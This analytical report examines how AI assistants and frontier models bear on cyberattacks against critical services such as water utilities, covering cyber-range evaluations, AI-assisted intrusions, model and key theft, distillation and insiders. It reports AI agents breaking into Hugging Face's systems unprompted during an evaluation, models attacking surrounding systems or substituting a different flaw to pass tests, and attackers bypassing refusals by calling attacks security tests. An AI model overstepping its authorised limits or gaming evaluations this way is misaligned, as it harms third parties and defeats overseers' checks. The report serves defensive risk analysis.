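Alder Valley Water is a fictional company that supplies 40,000 people from one treatment plant. Its technicians ask an AI assistant how to repair equipment, and the assistant drafts their work orders. The ratings below are illustrative judgements from the point of view of an attacker who wants to cause a particular physical effect.

| What the assistant holds | Value to an attacker | Can the utility change it after a leak? |
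|---|---|---|
| Piping and instrumentation diagrams | High: they show tanks, valves, sensors and mechanical safeguards | Hardly, without rebuilding part of the plant |
| Control programs with engineers' comments | High: they link each point to its equipment | In part, over months; the underlying process stays the same |
| Alarm limits and shutdown conditions | High: they show what would give an attack away or stop it | In part; many limits depend on what the equipment can bear |
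| Network diagram | High: it shows the way to the controllers | Yes, in weeks or months |
| Key to the work-order system | High while it works | Yes, in minutes, once the utility knows about the theft |
| Emergency procedures | Medium: they show how staff would respond | Yes, in weeks, but staff must learn the new ones |
| Inventory of equipment and software versions | Medium: it narrows the search for weaknesses | Slowly for equipment, faster for software |
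| Two years of pump and tank readings | Medium: they show what normal operation looks like | No, but they lose value as the plant changes |
| Technicians' questions and the assistant's notes | Usually low, occasionally high | Sometimes, by repairing the fault they mention |
| System instructions | Low, unless someone has pasted a key into them | Yes, in minutes |

After a leak, Alder Valley should replace the key first, because a thief can use it straight away, but the diagrams are the worse loss in the long run.

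How much the technicians' questions reveal depends on what else the thief has. Suppose a technician asks how to order a replacement for a failed level sensor, and the assistant replies that the part will arrive in March. This exchange is trivial on its own, but an attacker who also has a diagram showing that the tank has only two level sensors can infer that the operators will depend on a single reading until then. An ordinary document store would probably contain the diagram, but it might have no record of the conversation.

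### Doesn't this data already sit in ordinary files?

Most of this material also exists outside AI systems, which is a strong objection to treating context data as a new problem. Green and colleagues point out that engineers' workstations and backup servers hold piping diagrams and commented control programs, which an attacker can get with conventional tools. Manufacturers publish some technical specifications on their own websites. Volt Typhoon found diagrams on a file server, and Voltzite took configuration files from engineering workstations. No public account of these thefts describes the intruders taking the documents from an AI system. Securing an AI assistant would do very little to protect this material if the utility left its file server open.

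AI can still make matters worse, and the biggest reason is probably that operators pool data for it. Green and colleagues' attacker had to combine sources because no single device gave a full picture. An operator that gathers diagrams, alarm lists and readings in one place so an assistant can answer questions has already done some of that combining. This fits the agencies' warning about pooled data, though the extra risk is smaller at a utility that already keeps everything on one shared drive.

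AI also creates copies of an operator's data outside the operator's control. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, and a supplier may want to train its own models on the operator's data. The agencies advise operators to find out where such data is stored and who can access it, including from abroad. A supplier that serves a hundred utilities could hold documents about all of them, so a thief might learn more by breaking into the supplier than into any single utility.

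An AI assistant can also add access keys to what a thief finds, because an assistant that creates work orders or queries the historian needs more permissions than one that only reads documents. Ordinary software leaks keys too. In May 2025 intruders at a US utility took login tokens from the database of a mobile device management system and used them to move through the network, Help Net Security reports. The responders had so little monitoring data that they couldn't tell whether the intruders had moved towards the control systems. An AI assistant connected to many systems puts more of these keys in one place.

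An AI assistant's ability to search files quickly adds less to the risk than it first appears. An intruder with a stolen employee account could ask the assistant which alarms protect a certain tank and get an answer in seconds that might otherwise take days of reading. But somebody may see those questions in the assistant's logs. A careful intruder might prefer to copy the files and search them with a different model, in which case it would make little difference whether the utility had an AI assistant.

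## How much would capable AI help someone attack a critical service?

Current AI models can do much of the work in the first of Assante and Lee's two stages, in which an attacker breaks into a network and collects information. There is much less public evidence that they help with the second stage, in which the attacker designs a physical effect for one site and carries it out. Several attacks in 2026 damaged equipment or interrupted services, but no public account shows that AI played a part.

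### Simulated break-ins

The best public measurements of the first stage come from AISI, which builds cyber ranges (simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses) and directs models to attack them. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

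Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as a simulation of an industrial control system.

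OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts in an earlier AISI test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the May results, it completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | No |
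| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These are small samples. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so some of the improvement from 3 to 6 may be luck.

There is more data on the broader trend. AISI also estimates how long human experts take to do the cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, which would make it almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well.

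The two ranges are also easier than many real networks. Nobody watches for intruders, there is no defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Without that penalty, an attacker can keep trying and doesn't need a high success rate. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, the first clumsy attempt may alert the staff, who can then shut the intruder out. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another organisation, but that doesn't help a saboteur who wants to attack one particular power station.

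AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI has since built a better-defended range, and GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked it. This weakens the objection that AISI's ranges are too easy, although a simulation contains only the defences its builders chose.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

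OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them.
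- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive it. OpenAI released Astra two days later, after restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

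OpenAI's experts directed Astra at a well-protected web browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

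An outside test produced more mixed results. Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave both models 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires success against hardened systems. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have drawn better performance from the model. OpenAI describes its expert tests too briefly for outsiders to tell whether either explanation is right. OpenAI's incentives also leave the question open, since the designation requires the company to add costly protections but also advertises a powerful product.

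Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, where Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and Sol 51 percent. An attacker would need to be good at evasion to stay inside a utility's network for months, as Volt Typhoon did.

Neither of OpenAI's two conditions includes physical damage. Many of the industrial controllers that attackers reached in 2026 were directly accessible from the internet, so the attackers didn't need a zero-day. An Astra-class model would help attackers most at well-run sites, which until now only the best-funded attackers could expect to enter. It would help a thief more than a customer, because a thief who had the weights could probably train away the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol.

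### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that work through long tasks by using software tools, broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. At the time, they were running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can turn known flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI reports that it then paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it tightened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened the training meant to keep models within their authorised limits.

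Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test that tempted models to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

If OpenAI is right, the breach is a fair indication of what a thief could do with a stolen model, since the thief would run it without those safeguards. The breach shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, which AISI's early ranges could not show. It does not show whether they could damage machinery, because Hugging Face has no pumps or turbines.

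### Break-ins with ARTEX

Criminals and spies are already using AI to break into networks, and publicly available models have been enough so far. The clearest example is ARTEX, a free framework that turns a plain-language goal into commands for AI agents to carry out. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

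The FBI warned in an alert dated 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access, such as an administrator's, in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The targeted sectors include energy, health care and government, but the alert doesn't name any hospital or government department that attackers breached with ARTEX, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

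ARTEX lets a small group attack a very large number of organisations, but most of the attacks seem to fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two campaigns:

| Campaign | Organisations or accounts targeted | Known to be compromised | Known success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 | About 4 percent |
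| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | About 7 percent |

The true rates may be higher, because victims don't always notice or report a break-in. Even a 4 percent success rate works well for a thief who wants personal data and doesn't care whose. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attacks, most of which used ARTEX, yielded about 8.2 million records. A 4 percent success rate is much less useful to an attacker who needs to break into one particular utility, though it would suit one willing to disrupt any utility.

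ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect it to an outside one. None of the attackers described here needed stolen weights to do this. The FBI found that attackers most often choose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, partly because these rarely refuse when the user describes an attack as a security test. Others use paid models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents, probably run by ARTEX, searching for other people's keys to commercial models and then using the stolen keys to pay for more searching.

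### An attempt on a water utility

The best-documented attempt to use AI against a utility's control systems took place in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. An unknown attacker was using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help steal data from Mexican government bodies, and one of the victims was the city's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them.

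According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker showed no prior interest in industrial equipment. While searching the utility's office network, Claude found a server that passed data between that network and the control systems. It identified the server as a valuable target without being given any industrial context, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

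Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program, and kept improving it during the intrusion. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, the techniques were well known. Dragos's main finding was that work on tools that would normally take days or weeks took hours, which leaves defenders less time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant.

Dragos draws a fairly sceptical conclusion. It has seen no attacker use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it says that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems. (Playing down the threat is not obviously in Dragos's commercial interest.)

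Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion from the same case, arguing that a model able to recognise an industrial gateway supplies exactly the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. That seems overstated, because recognising the gateway only shows an attacker where the controls are. Damaging the plant also requires knowing how it works, and nothing in the Monterrey case tested that knowledge.

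Other attackers have used AI to target the controllers themselves. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that unnamed actors were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The warning covers every generation of one widely used controller family, including its safety controllers (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*).

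Drives & Controls (2026) reports that the agencies called this an active threat that could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. But the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, notes that the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. These actors seem to have begun what Assante and Lee call the second stage. They can read and change the contents of some controllers, but that is still some way from producing a chosen effect.

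### From access to physical damage

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version failed on the range's ordinary office computing, so AISI couldn't say how good it was at industrial attacks. The newer version's success doesn't establish that a model can complete the second stage, or that it could work out how an unfamiliar plant behaves or defeat a real safety system. AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks and reports only whether the model completed the attack.

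Real attacks from 2026 give a better idea of how much this engineering knowledge matters. In one, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration changed valve settings in an Israeli food producer's cooling system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

The makers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, did not get nearly as far. A mistake in the code that checks for the right target causes the malware to delete itself before it does anything. The function that was supposed to raise chlorine levels only adds text to a file. Help Net Security takes both cases from a review by the security company Kaspersky, whose researchers call many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

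A capable model could probably have fixed the coding mistake in minutes, since these models are best at writing and debugging software. It is less clear that a model could have supplied the missing engineering knowledge. Textbooks, and no doubt the training data, cover pumps and chlorine in general but not the limits and safeguards of a particular plant, which is why process comprehension depends so much on stolen documents.

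However, an attacker doesn't need to understand each site if all the sites use the same simple equipment. On one night in October 2026, intruders turned up the temperature of commercial refrigerators and freezers across France. They targeted about 700 sites and caused at least 15 fires, and one supermarket owner estimated the total cost at up to tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy. Several of the units were obsolete or ran outdated software.

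The same campaign hit several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran denies involvement.

The attack on French refrigerators is the strongest example of how attackers can cause physical damage without engineering knowledge. Anyone knows that warmth can spoil food, or the blood supplies that a later attack threatened. The hard part is finding and reaching hundreds of devices, and the kind of automation ARTEX offers could help with that.

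It is unknown whether AI helped in France. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* reports that the French services found a Chinese-made scanning tool, but its summary of their findings doesn't mention AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Iran had used a Chinese AI model, but he offered no evidence and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

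### What still limits the damage

In late July 2026, attackers interfered with the control systems of more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. Staff had the plant under manual control in roughly 90 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the other utilities kept running by switching to manual procedures, and officials found no contamination. Nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes researchers who suspect an Iran-linked group, though officials had not named anyone.

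Manual control works however good the attacker's software is, because a person at the pump doesn't depend on the compromised controller. It is easier at a small town's waterworks, which has few pumps and a reserve in its water towers, than on a regional electricity grid. A utility that has cut staff because of automation may not have enough people to try it. An attack on many sites at once would also stretch the engineers and contractors who normally help out. Longer interruptions may already have happened. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* mentions a British power plant that was offline for several days in August 2026, but doesn't give enough detail to judge the cause.

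Safety systems are a second obstacle. Some are purely mechanical, like the check valves in Green and colleagues' test system. Others are computers with their own weaknesses, and the warning about Siemens safety controllers suggests that attackers are studying them. A model could help somebody learn how such a controller communicates. The makers of Triton had to work that out for themselves, and Triton still failed after they had done so.

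AI might help more with the differences between sites. Matching a controller's points to the right valves and pumps requires slow work with documents, which current models are good at. An attacker with a complete set of stolen diagrams might save weeks, but the model's errors would be a problem. The GTG-1002 operators could quickly test a password that Claude had made up, but an attacker may discover a wrong guess about a valve only when the attack fails in front of the plant's staff. To avoid this, the attacker still has to test the attack on similar equipment, which costs money and which a model cannot do alone.

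### Alarmed and sceptical readings

| Question | Alarmed reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who can now break in? | People with little skill can attack hundreds of organisations at once | They mostly reach poorly protected ones, which older tools could also have reached |
| Can AI replace an industrial engineer? | A model picked out an industrial gateway without industrial context, and newer models are stronger | No public case shows a model designing a physical effect for a real plant |
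| Will the defences hold? | Astra finds unknown flaws in well-protected software | Mechanical safeguards and staff at the pumps don't rely on software |
| How long will the limits last? | The length of tasks models can complete doubles every few months | Plants still differ, and attackers still need equipment for testing |

The evidence fits both readings, largely because they concern different stages of an attack. Consistent results from several independent sources support the alarmed reading on network entry, but the sceptical reading has been right so far about physical damage.

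Its weakness is that much of its evidence is already old. The Monterrey attacker used models available by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and Astra, so little can be inferred from Dragos's findings about what those models could do in the same position. A more informative test would be to give a current model the documents for a realistic plant with a working safety system, and ask it to produce one chosen effect without being noticed. AISI's published results don't include such a test. Until somebody publishes one, the claim that AI will soon supply the missing engineering knowledge is plausible but unproven.

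No public case links stolen model weights to physical sabotage. The AI-assisted attackers whose models are known used paid accounts, other people's keys or free models, and the saboteurs who did physical damage apparently used simple methods. This is good evidence that stolen weights have not been necessary, but weaker evidence that nobody has used them. Investigators could study the use of Claude in Monterrey because Gambit recovered the attacker's files. A careful attacker running a stolen model would leave no prompts with a provider and might leave nothing on the victim's network to show which model was used.

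## What has been stolen so far?

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the finished weights of a frontier model. Thieves have accessed unfinished models at a hosting company, copied people's conversations with AI systems and taken large numbers of access keys. Most seem to have wanted money, and no public account connects any of these thefts to an attack on a critical service.

### Weights

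The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts and backed by many governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still seemed true of frontier models in mid-November 2026.

However, a developer may not notice that somebody has copied its weights, or may notice and keep quiet. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), hackers broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems that house its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public, because the hackers had taken no information about customers or partners, and it didn't tell the police, because it saw no link to a foreign government. The public found out from the New York Times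 in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. If a similar delay applied to weights, a theft in the second half of 2026 could stay secret until late 2027.

The best-known leak of model weights probably came from someone who had permission to download them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits each, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller ones on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of its time, so the leak provides little evidence about how much harm a stolen frontier model could do.

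Security researchers have also shown that outsiders can reach private models at the companies that host them. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year-long project in which the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The researchers got past the barriers between customers on all three platforms and say they accessed millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code. Wiz reported the weaknesses, and the companies fixed them. In the real breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

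### The Fireworks AI breaches

In October 2026, intruders twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Its more than 10,000 customers include Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Somebody had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, settings where software often keeps passwords and keys. At that point Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

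The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruders used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and says it has seen no successful access to its customer platform since 25 October.

On 9 November the company changed its account of what the intruders had accessed. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the new statement that, for a limited set of accounts, there was also an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. Inc. Russia also lists model weights among the compromised data.

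Several important details are still unclear:

- Fireworks has not named the customers whose models the intruders reached, or said what the models could do.
- Reports disagree about which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, links them to the first, while Inc. Russia links them to the second.
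- An "impact" on a model might mean that somebody copied the whole file, or only that somebody could have opened it.
- The size of the second breach, tens of thousands of files, comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.
- Fireworks says evidence links a criminal group to the first breach. According to Claims Journal, it gave no information about who was responsible for the second.

If the intruders did copy these files, the International AI Safety Report's finding no longer holds for weights in general. But the loss is probably much less serious than the theft of a frontier model. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so an "incomplete model" may well be a free model that a customer had started to train further. The thief would then gain only what that training had added, and the customer's dataset may be worth more than the half-trained model. A model like the water company's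 anomaly detector would be an exception, because it has no free substitute. None of the customers named in public reports is an electricity, water or health care provider.

Much more is known about the context data. Notion had used Fireworks to sort people's AI conversations into categories, for a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, the attackers obtained transcripts from less than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces. Most of the records did not include the author's name or workspace number, but they contained everything people had typed, including any passwords.

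Notion's experience also shows how slowly a customer can learn what it has lost. When Notion heard about the breach on 2 November, it believed that only artificial test data was involved. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the data might be real, and Notion had a confirmed list on 8 November, 15 days after the second breach.

Fireworks says its main services keep no customer data by default, and that it has no evidence of prompts or outputs leaking from its inference traffic (the live requests that models answer). This is hard to reconcile with Notion's lost conversations unless Notion had sent them to Fireworks as stored files for sorting, which a promise not to keep live traffic wouldn't cover. Notion seems likely to have done this, because its response included deleting its files from Fireworks' systems.

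Uber lost personal data about its drivers, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Early reports were of thousands of people affected in a few US states, but Inc. Russia later put the total at almost 150,000. The data would help a thief impersonate a driver rather than interrupt Uber's transport service.

Cursor's losses come closest to the context-data route to sabotage, because the attacker used stolen records to tamper with other people's software. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* gives the sequence:

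1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies shared. The attacker obtained the key through Fireworks.
2. The storage area held records of sessions in which AI agents had written code, mostly from 2025. The attacker copied them.
3. Some of the records contained customers' or staff's login details in readable form. Cursor says this affected fewer than 0.01 percent of its customers.
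4. The login details opened some of Cursor's business tools, where the attacker found old code, support messages and more credentials.
5. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to replace a popular add-on, Anthropic's Claude Code extension, with a tampered copy. The copy tried to give the attacker a permanent way into each user's computer.

The tampered copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received it. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

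Each step relied on something the previous one had exposed, and the attacker never needed a model's weights. Most of the session records were about a year old, but a few still contained working credentials. An attacker targeting a utility could use the same kind of chain to get onto the computer of an engineer or a software supplier. There is no public sign that this attacker tried to.

### Stolen access

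The thieves at Fireworks probably wanted keys rather than models. The company describes the breaches as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", the use of someone else's access to a large language model at their expense. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no common weakness and too little evidence to blame a single group.

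A key is a string of characters that software sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who has the string can usually send requests too. Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the affected platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single request about half an hour after the theft, then waited days before using it heavily.

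| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seventh day |
| Requests | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Average rate | 7 per second | 36 per second |
| Successful requests | About 90 percent | More than 1 million |

At list prices, the two thefts together cost more than $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful request. Nearly all of that came after the waiting period, so replacing the keys within three days would have prevented most of it, but only if the companies had known about the thefts. In the first case, the thief made 14 to 120 requests a day during the wait, apparently to check that the key still worked. That little activity is easy to miss on a busy account.

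Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, describe a market behind these thefts, in which some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others who resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that some of Mandiant's clients incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations. The victims included companies in finance, retail, technology and transport, and the reported harm to all of them is financial.

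Resellers attract buyers because they make expensive models cheaper to use, and presumably because buyers don't have to give the provider a name. Anonymity matters more for sabotage. If Anthropic or OpenAI notices a suspicious request, the provider's records point to the company that owns the key. Blocking that key doesn't help much if the buyer can get another the next day.

Thieves can get an organisation's AI keys by breaking into a supplier that holds them. In May 2026 an intruder got into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which provides software for testing AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust said the intruder probably gained access to the keys its customers use for AI models. At least one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious increases in their use of AI. Braintrust advised all its customers to replace their keys.

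Thieves also look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Companies such as Symantec and Amazon have observed this with decoys, which are machines that look like real AI servers but have no legitimate users, so every request to them is suspicious. Decoys show what thieves look for but not how many real servers the thieves find.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Stolen access is more serious when most people can't buy the model. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to its systems. The group combined that access with details from a breach at another company, Mercor, to work out where to find the model.

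Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that attackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to AI models. Mercor confirmed the breach. Reports that the attackers also obtained customers' datasets and information about customers' secret projects were unconfirmed at the time. The Mythos case suggests that at least some information about Anthropic leaked.

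The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating. Nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could cut off access once it found out.

The case is still worrying because the people involved seem to have been enthusiasts with little money and no state backing. RAND's classification would probably put them at OC1, apart from the insider's access. A more capable group could have used the same route for an attack. More careful users may also have used it without anyone telling a journalist.

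### Distillation campaigns

Distillation needs neither a stolen key nor a break-in, because the person doing it can open ordinary accounts. They send the original model a large number of questions, save the answers, and train a new model to reproduce them. In its simplest form, training reduces this quantity:

loss = − average of log p(answer | question)

Here p is the probability that the new model gives to the original's answer, so the loss falls as the new model becomes more likely to give that answer. The new model tends to improve most in the subjects the questions covered, so someone who asks only about programming will mostly copy programming skill.

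In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It later accused Alibaba of the same thing and gave larger figures of 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 queries per account. Over a hypothetical 60 days, each account would have averaged about 19 queries a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Spreading the queries this way hides the campaign from any check that looks at one account at a time, so the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

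If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 28.8 million answers would total 28.8 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so this would be far too little to build one from scratch. It would be a large amount for improving an existing model, which is how developers normally use distillation.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and can't see what anyone did with the answers. Calling distillation theft is also debatable. Distillation breaks the terms customers agree to, but they have paid for the answers, and AI companies themselves train models on text that other people wrote.

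In September 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation campaigns. The US government therefore treats these campaigns as a security problem as well as a dispute between competitors.

For critical services, the main concern is that distillation could give a saboteur a better free model without the saboteur stealing anything. The people who train the new model choose which answers to include, so they can leave out the refusals. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, and attackers already use DeepSeek's models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation improves these models, because the companies also do a great deal of their own research.

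### Insiders

An employee may already have access to files that an outside thief would have to break in to get. The clearest case is Linwei (Leon) Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

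The files described Google's AI chips and the software that manages the work of its data centres, according to TechSpot's *Former Google engineer indicted for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. They did not contain a model. The information in them helps a company build its own AI infrastructure but is of little use to someone planning to attack a power station.

The case is more useful as evidence about detection, since Google questioned Ding only in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began. Ding converted the material into another format to get past Google's monitoring software. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was away.

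In the most recent case, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The company added a camera to the room, which the FBI says filmed an OpenAI engineer checking behind the television. Federal prosecutors charged him in October with trying to intercept private conversations, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. He has not been convicted. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that he faces up to five years in prison.

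OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for, or whether anyone else was involved. Even so, conversations between executives could reveal information useful to someone trying to steal weights, such as where the company keeps its models and who can access them.

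According to the complaint, the engineer also used an AI productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars for about a month. This is a small example of an insider using a company's AI assistant to plan. Keeping logs of such questions also has a benefit, because they can become evidence.

### The cases compared

The table below leaves out the thefts most clearly linked to critical services, those by Volt Typhoon and Voltzite, because the data didn't come from AI systems. These groups wanted to know how a site works, whereas the people who stole from AI companies mostly wanted money, technology or free use of a model.

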